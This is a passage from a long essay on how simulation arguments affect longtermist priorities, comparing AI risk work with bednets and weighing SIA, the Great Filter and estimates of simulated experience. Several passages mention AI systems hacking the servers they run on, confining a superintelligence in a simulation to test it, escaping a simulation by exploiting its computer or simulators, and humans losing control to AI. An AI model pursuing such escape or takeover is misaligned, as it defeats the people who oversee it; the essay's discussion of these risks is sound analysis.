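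The commenter thought even this cosmologist was overconfident, because nothing justifies stopping at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the lower limit is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the average is a tenth as large, and it approaches zero as the limit does. The commenter added that at a risk of 0.43% a year, the universe would almost certainly not have lasted 13.8 billion years.

That is true of a known risk, but the cosmologist is uncertain about the risk, as described above. The cosmologist assigns about 90% probability to risks too small to have ended the universe by now, so its survival is no surprise. Given that survival, the average risk falls to about 1 in 3 trillion a year. But the simulators may have started the simulation a century ago and invented everything before that. In that case, a century of survival would lower the average only to roughly 1 in 20,000 a year.

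The cosmologist also ignores the reasons people have given for expecting a shutdown. Greene points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that the unsimulated computer has to do all the computing, including the computing for any simulations that simulated people run. Programmers today usually stop a program that exhausts its resources, because that is simpler and safer than having it modify itself. Simulators who study history would have another reason to stop a simulation, since changing the laws of physics or people's desires to prevent nested simulations could make the results useless.

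On this account, the danger is greatest when a civilization begins running ancestor simulations. Because this danger occurs once, it does not compound like a yearly risk. If simulators stop 99% of worlds at that point, the future keeps about 1% of its expected value, no matter how long it would have lasted. People could at least partly avoid the danger by not running such simulations.

Greene imagines a programmer, Margaret, who can simulate her own past millions of times and sets the program to end any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to do the same. If Margaret is simulated too, running the program will end her life. Greene thinks this kind of risk is a reason to doubt that ancestor simulations would be worth creating.

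### The self-indication assumption and extinction

SIA had seemed to give a separate reason for pessimism about the future. We see no sign of civilizations spreading through space, so something must make them rare, which Hanson called the Great Filter. Suppose that only one star in ten billion produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies. This could be because only one star in ten billion produces a civilization as advanced as ours and all of those spread, or because one in a hundred does but only one in 100 million of those civilizations spreads.

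The second case has 100 million times as many civilizations at our stage, so SIA favors it by that factor. Katja Grace used this reasoning in 2010 to argue that the main obstacle is probably still ahead of us.

In 2021, Mark Xu published a post based on interviews with Shulman that added simulated people to the argument. A civilization that spread between galaxies could use a small part of its computing to simulate people in our apparent situation. Suppose it produced a trillion times as many such people per galaxy as would exist if civilizations like ours were common but nearly always died out. SIA would then favor the simulation explanation by a trillion to one, other things equal. It would imply that we are in a simulation run by a civilization that survived, and would no longer imply that unsimulated civilizations usually fail.

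A factor that large can also outweigh serious doubts about whether simulated people would be conscious, which some would consider a reason to distrust SIA. Xu and Shulman said they were examining what follows from SIA, not endorsing it as a basis for decisions, and that they preferred approaches close to Armstrong's.

Their conclusion may sound reassuring about extinction, but one commenter separated it into four questions:

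| Question | Answer under SIA |
|---|---|
| Are we simulated? | Almost certainly |
| If we are simulated, do unsimulated civilizations usually fail after reaching our stage? | Not necessarily |
| If we are unsimulated, will our civilization probably fail to spread? | Yes |
| If we are simulated, will our world probably end before we spread? | Yes, because short simulations are cheaper and so more common |

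The commenter thought that the second question almost never matters for decisions, because it is not about our world. A second commenter tentatively disagreed. A third was most interested in the third question, since our choices have much larger consequences if we are unsimulated. The answers to the last two questions are both discouraging for far-future work, because either our world will probably stop early or we face an obstacle that very few civilizations overcome, which suggests that efforts to overcome it rarely succeed.

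### AI risk work and people alive now

In all these arguments, the value of AI risk work depends on its effect on the far future. But an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the roughly eight billion people alive now. If those people are simulated and conscious, their deaths matter as much as simulated deaths from malaria.

Shulman had already made a case for this work that does not depend on the far future. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he argued that disasters that could kill billions of living people are alarmingly likely and that reducing the risk is affordable. The notes from 80,000 Hours value an American life at $4 million, so saving all Americans would be worth $1,300 trillion. On those figures, the US government should pay up to $13 billion to lower the risk of everyone's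 death by one part in 100,000. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley later argued that longtermists should ask governments for policies that pass this kind of ordinary cost-benefit test.

An altruist choosing between AI work and bednets has to apply a stricter test, because bednets save a life for about $4,000, a thousandth of the government's figure. Lowering the risk that everyone dies by one part in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, and bednets would save as many for $320 million. If AI work can achieve that reduction for less, it is better than bednets even if only the present generation counts. If campaigns for farm animals do ten times as much good per dollar as bednets, AI work would have to achieve it for less than $32 million to be better than those campaigns.

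The simulation also has to last long enough for the catastrophe to happen. Bednets start saving lives almost at once, whereas AI work achieves nothing in a simulation that ends before dangerous AI arrives. If half of the relevant simulations end by then, the $320 million limit falls to $160 million. This is a serious problem if simulators stop when computing costs rise, since advanced AI could raise those costs. But a commenter on Xu's post suggested that aliens might simulate civilizations to learn how often they destroy themselves, which would give them a reason to keep the simulation running through the dangerous period.

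On this case, AI work keeps most of its value when it could prevent deaths soon, such as by making the first very powerful systems safe and securing them against takeover. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said it could matter enormously whether people have two years or two months for some of these tasks, because AI systems might by then be able to hack the servers they run on. Slowing development at that point could help people alive now as well as later generations.

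Work on which values should guide the settlement of space loses nearly all its value in a short simulation. Preventing a takeover that would leave people alive and comfortable but without control of the future loses most of its value. So does the main alternative that MacAskill discussed in 2019, investing money for longtermists to use at a more influential time, because the simulation would probably end before they could spend it.

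## Disputes over the assumptions, 2021 to 2026

In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) observes that simulation-based objections to longtermism are not prominent in two of its best-known books, Ord's (2020) and MacAskill's (2022), although many philosophically minded effective altruists take them seriously. He also quotes Greaves and MacAskill, who think one of the most likely flaws in their own argument is that it may rely on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

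When simulations do come up, a common response is that the far future is so big that it would still take priority after any discount. In *Some research questions that you may want to tackle*, Bergman (2022) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for a proper comparison between spending the next dollar on longtermist projects and spending it on animal welfare. Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the answer was obvious. He estimated that a dollar spent well on longtermist projects has a 1 in 10¹³ chance of making the future go much better, and that such an improvement would be worth at least 10⁵⁰ happy lives. That makes the dollar worth at least 10³⁷ happy lives on average, while he valued a dollar spent on animals at one happy life at most.

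Lukas Finnveden objected that short-term helping might also happen in many simulations, and linked to Tomasik's essay. Stein-Perlman was willing to adjust the numbers by a factor of 10¹² for this, and said the long-term effects would still dominate. Finnveden thought 10¹² might be too low. If there is a 0.1% chance that future civilizations spend 0.01% of their 10⁵⁰ lives on ancestor simulations, the expected number of simulated lives is 10⁴³. If each simulation uses as much computing as 10¹² lives, there are 10³¹ simulations, and short-term helping does 10³¹ times as much good as it seems to.

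Even so, the far-future dollar is still ahead by a factor of a million. Changing Finnveden's inputs one or two at a time shows which of them matter:

| Inputs | Multiplier on short-term helping | Advantage of the far-future dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's figures | 10³¹ | 10⁶ |
| Future a million times larger | 10³⁷ | 10⁶ |
| Each simulation uses 10¹⁰ lives' worth of computing | 10³³ | 10⁴ |
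| 10¹⁰ lives each, and 0.1% of all lives are in ancestor simulations | 10³⁷ | 1 |
| 10¹² lives each, and a 10⁻¹⁵ share | 10²³ | 10¹⁴ |

The size of the future cancels out, as it did for Tomasik. The result depends on the share of computing used for ancestor simulations, the size of each simulation, and the chance that a dollar changes the future. If that chance is a million times smaller than Stein-Perlman supposed, the two dollars are equally good on Finnveden's figures. Without simulations, the far-future dollar would still be 10³¹ times better, so nobody would need to estimate the chance carefully.

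Finnveden's multiplier assumes that every ancestor simulation covers our period, which favors near-term giving. If only 1% do, as Tomasik guessed, a far-future dollar does 10⁸ times as much good as a near-term one. Stein-Perlman's assumption that a dollar buys a whole happy life also favors near-term giving. At $4,000 per life saved, a far-future dollar would do about four billion times as much good as a dollar spent on bednets, using Finnveden's original figures.

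### How small F could be

A similar dispute over Tomasik's formula arose in the comments on *Thresholds #1*, a post about how cost-effective longtermist projects should be. Ericson, a researcher at the donor advice organisation SoGive, published it in July 2023. One commenter thought that F, the share of computed experience in detailed simulations of planets at our stage, was far below Tomasik's guess of one millionth. If the future is worth 10³⁰ times as much as this century, most of its experience, including the simulated part, probably belongs to later stages of civilization.

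The commenter therefore expected F to be about as small as E/N, which is near-term experience on Earth divided by everything an average civilization eventually computes. If E/N is 10⁻³⁰, L/S is about 5 × 10³⁰, half of what it would be with no simulations. Far-future work is then much better than near-term work unless the future is almost impossible to influence.

Setting F equal to E/N assumes that an average civilization simulates only one planet like ours. A few civilizations that simulate many such planets could raise that average enormously. If one civilization in a billion spent a billionth of its computed experience on them, F would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is a trillion times E/N.

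Tomasik thought F might fall below 10⁻¹⁵. Even at that value, there are 10¹⁵ simulated planets for every unsimulated one, and L/S is 10¹⁶. A person deciding for all copies can keep L/S above 10²⁰ only if they put the chance that F is a millionth below 1 in 10¹³. A person who counts as one individual under the self-sampling assumption needs far less confidence to do so.

Another commenter doubted that F could have any meaningful value. Most simulated beings people have created are video game characters, and the typical one may be a zergling, a small alien from the strategy game *StarCraft*. A zergling that examined itself would find that it was flat and made of about 38 by 94 "atoms" (pixels). It could learn almost nothing about the people playing the game, and even less about whoever was ultimately responsible if the players were simulated too. The commenter thought we were in the same position,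 so any figure for F would rest on arbitrary assumptions.

This is a good objection to Stafforini's claim that simulators would restart a world after its people killed themselves, the version of the argument the commenter mainly had in mind. It is weaker against Tomasik's formula because F is a share, so it already allows for most simulations being nothing like Earth. The commenter also argued that simulators would prefer battles to people typing in offices about existential risk, but that is itself a guess about what simulators want.

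Ignorance about simulators does not automatically favor the far future, either. If you spread your belief about F evenly over every order of magnitude from 10⁻³⁰ to 1, its average is about 1.4%. If you also decide for all copies, L/S is about 700, far below Tomasik's 10 million. Even if you refuse to put any probabilities on F, you still have to choose where to give, and leaving simulations out of the calculation has the same effect as setting F to zero.

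A third commenter thought, like Vallinder in 2013, that the chance of living in a short simulation matters little on its own. The argument works only if simulations are disproportionately short-lived and your decisions match those of the people in them, although the self-indication assumption can replace the second condition.

The third commenter also mentioned the evidentialist's wager, the argument that someone unsure whether to count linked decisions should mostly act as if they count, because much more is at stake if they do. In the earlier example with a 10% chance that nobody runs simulations, L/S was 10³⁰ for a person who counted only one individual. If that person gives a 1% chance to the view that all copies count and adds up the stakes under both views, L/S falls to about 10⁸. Some philosophers deny that stakes can be compared across decision theories in this way.

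### How likely we are to be simulated

Philosophers have written more about the probability that we are simulated than about F. Besides the figures of about 20% for Bostrom and 25% for Chalmers, Harris mentions Eric Schwitzgebel, who considers the hypothesis highly improbable but worth taking into account in practice.

Thomas (2021, *Simulation Expectation*) argues for a much higher probability that we are simulated. The usual argument needs evidence that simulated people greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, but if we are simulated, we can hardly know how many people live in the unsimulated world. Thomas therefore asks what we should expect if we are unsimulated. Our descendants could easily run enormous numbers of simulations of this century, perhaps on a whim. Even if they probably won't, a small chance that they will can mean a high expected number of simulated people per unsimulated person.

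In his example, you think that if you are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that there are no simulated people like you and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 10. If there are simulations, you are 100 times as likely to be in one as outside, so the possibilities compare as follows:

| Possibility | Relative weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, and there are no simulations | 9 | 8% |
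| Unsimulated, and there are simulations | 1 | 1% |
| Simulated | 100 | 91% |

Thomas proves that, on his assumptions, the odds that we are simulated must be at least as high as the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people like us. This is a problem for anyone who prefers a probability like 20%, or odds of one to four. They must think that, if we are unsimulated, there is at most a 1 in 4 million chance of a future with a million simulated people like us for each unsimulated one.

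The argument assumes that you have no strong evidence of being unsimulated. Thomas's main worry is that we seem to know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably fake most of that to save computing power, so if we really know it, we have evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas tentatively replies that we may know only that the universe looks this way, which would be equally true in a good simulation.

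Carlsmith defends a different version of Bostrom's argument that needs no evidence about future civilizations' computing power. Its only claim is that if most people in a situation like ours are simulated, we probably are too, because the rest of our evidence is about as likely whether or not we are simulated. He accepts that Thomas has found a constraint on our beliefs, but says we can satisfy it by lowering the expected ratio. We would then have to be almost certain that, if we are unsimulated, few people like us will ever be simulated. Carlsmith notes that this could obviously happen if civilization never reaches advanced technology, which would also be bad news for longtermists.

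Harris gives a more hopeful reason to expect few simulations. Greene argues that a simulated civilization risks a shutdown if it runs ancestor simulations. Harris adds that the people it simulates might later cause a shutdown by running simulations of their own, and so on. He thinks advanced civilizations would understand this danger, and that each would have reason not to run ancestor simulations, whatever the others did.

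This supports Bostrom's second option but does not show that F is close to zero. If 99.9% of civilizations refrained and the rest spent a millionth of their computing on planets like ours, F would be 10⁻⁹ and L/S would be 10¹⁰. Simulators could also stop each world before its people were able to run simulations, which would prevent the chain that Harris describes. The simulations that matter most to Tomasik's argument are short ones like these, although a cautious simulator further down might shut down any world that tried to run even those.

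How much the probability matters depends on how you use it. The table uses Tomasik's other figures, and assumes that F is either a millionth or zero:

| Chance that simulations like this are common | Far-future value left after a simple discount | L/S, counting one individual | L/S, deciding for all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10³¹ | 10⁹ |
| 20% | 80% | 8 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 91% | 9% | 9 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |

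Replacing Bostrom's figure with the one in Thomas's example changes L/S by less than a factor of 10 in either column. Counting all copies instead of one individual changes it by a factor of more than 10²². Settling the decision theory and estimating F would therefore help far more in choosing between AI work and bednets than a better estimate of the chance that we are simulated.

Carlsmith describes another way simulation arguments may affect priorities. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared following strange philosophical arguments to riding a "train to crazy town". She had been more willing to focus entirely on the far future before she considered the train's later stops, which include simulation arguments. Those stops made her more sympathetic to people who had got off before longtermism.

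### Influence on a larger world

In the arguments so far, being simulated only reduces what far-future work can achieve. Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, argues that it could also increase it. If every mathematically possible universe exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, some universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain simulations of us. Our descendants might then be able to influence one of those universes by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the simulators' psychology, or the simulators might let them out from kindness or for company. The argument requires only that what we do also happens in some simulations with valuable outside worlds, not that we are probably simulated.

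Dai does not suggest attempting this now. A superintelligence descended from us would first have to work out whether it was a good idea, and people could lose most of the possible value through a philosophical mistake. Dai therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical ability grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users rather than merely defer to them. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* similarly lists views on the simulation among the things a future society could get badly wrong.

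This supports one kind of AI work, but that work achieves nothing if the simulation ends before a superintelligence can act, while short-term helping still does some good. Simulators with unlimited computing power might run whole histories, but Tomasik argues that civilizations inside those histories would probably run short simulations of their own, and that most of our copies would live in these short simulations.

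Dai is unsure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets you to hand over money by promising an absurdly large reward that you cannot quite rule out. The stakes might be infinite, since, as Carlsmith points out, the laws of physics that seem to limit what we can affect may not apply outside a simulation. If they are infinite, comparing finite values of L and S could miss what matters most.

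### Simulations for studying AI

Many of these arguments would be easier to assess if we knew why anyone would simulate a century like ours. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, describes some practical reasons. Researchers could simulate many variations of the 21st century and count how often nuclear war breaks out. They could introduce a new technology in a simulation to see whether it destroys civilization, or confine a superintelligent AI there to test whether it is safe to release.

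Simulations for these purposes could often stop once the researchers had their answer. This would make worlds like ours more common and shorter, which would raise F. But researchers would not always need the inhabitants to be conscious, and only simulations with conscious people and animals count toward F.

Saad thinks that if technological progress continues over the next century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible. If they do, he gives a 75% chance that people or AI systems will run thousands of them, with or without realizing that they contain conscious minds. Together these figures imply a 45% chance, given continued progress, that thousands will be run. This is not an estimate of F, since most such simulations might be for work or leisure and look nothing like our history. But the simulations could contain vast suffering,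 which suggests another priority for people worried about AI. Saad thinks that delaying work on such risks would have substantial downsides.

*Our Reality*, a 2025 LessWrong post, proposes that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours is simulating many civilizations to learn what kinds of rival AI it will meet as it spreads through space. On this account, the simulation ends or restarts when humans lose control to an AI, or when they do something that ensures they will never build a superintelligence.

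One commenter found this more convincing than any earlier version of the simulation argument, and began to worry about "being shut down even if we succeed at alignment". Another suggested pausing AI development for a limited time. In such a world, the simulators would have to wait for their answer, which would give everyone alive more time, while solving the alignment problem might not. An indefinite pause could be fatal, because the simulators would learn that no superintelligence was coming.

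Other readers thought the idea should not change anyone's plans. One argued that simulators would learn most from a world with the same physics as their own, so people should follow about the same policy whether or not they are simulated. Another doubted that simulators would simulate a whole Earth when a much simpler model, perhaps with no conscious beings in it, could predict roughly what kind of AI humans would build. According to the post, many apparent people may have no experiences. If only the people developing AI were conscious, bednets would help nobody, and keeping the simulation running longer would benefit only the developers.
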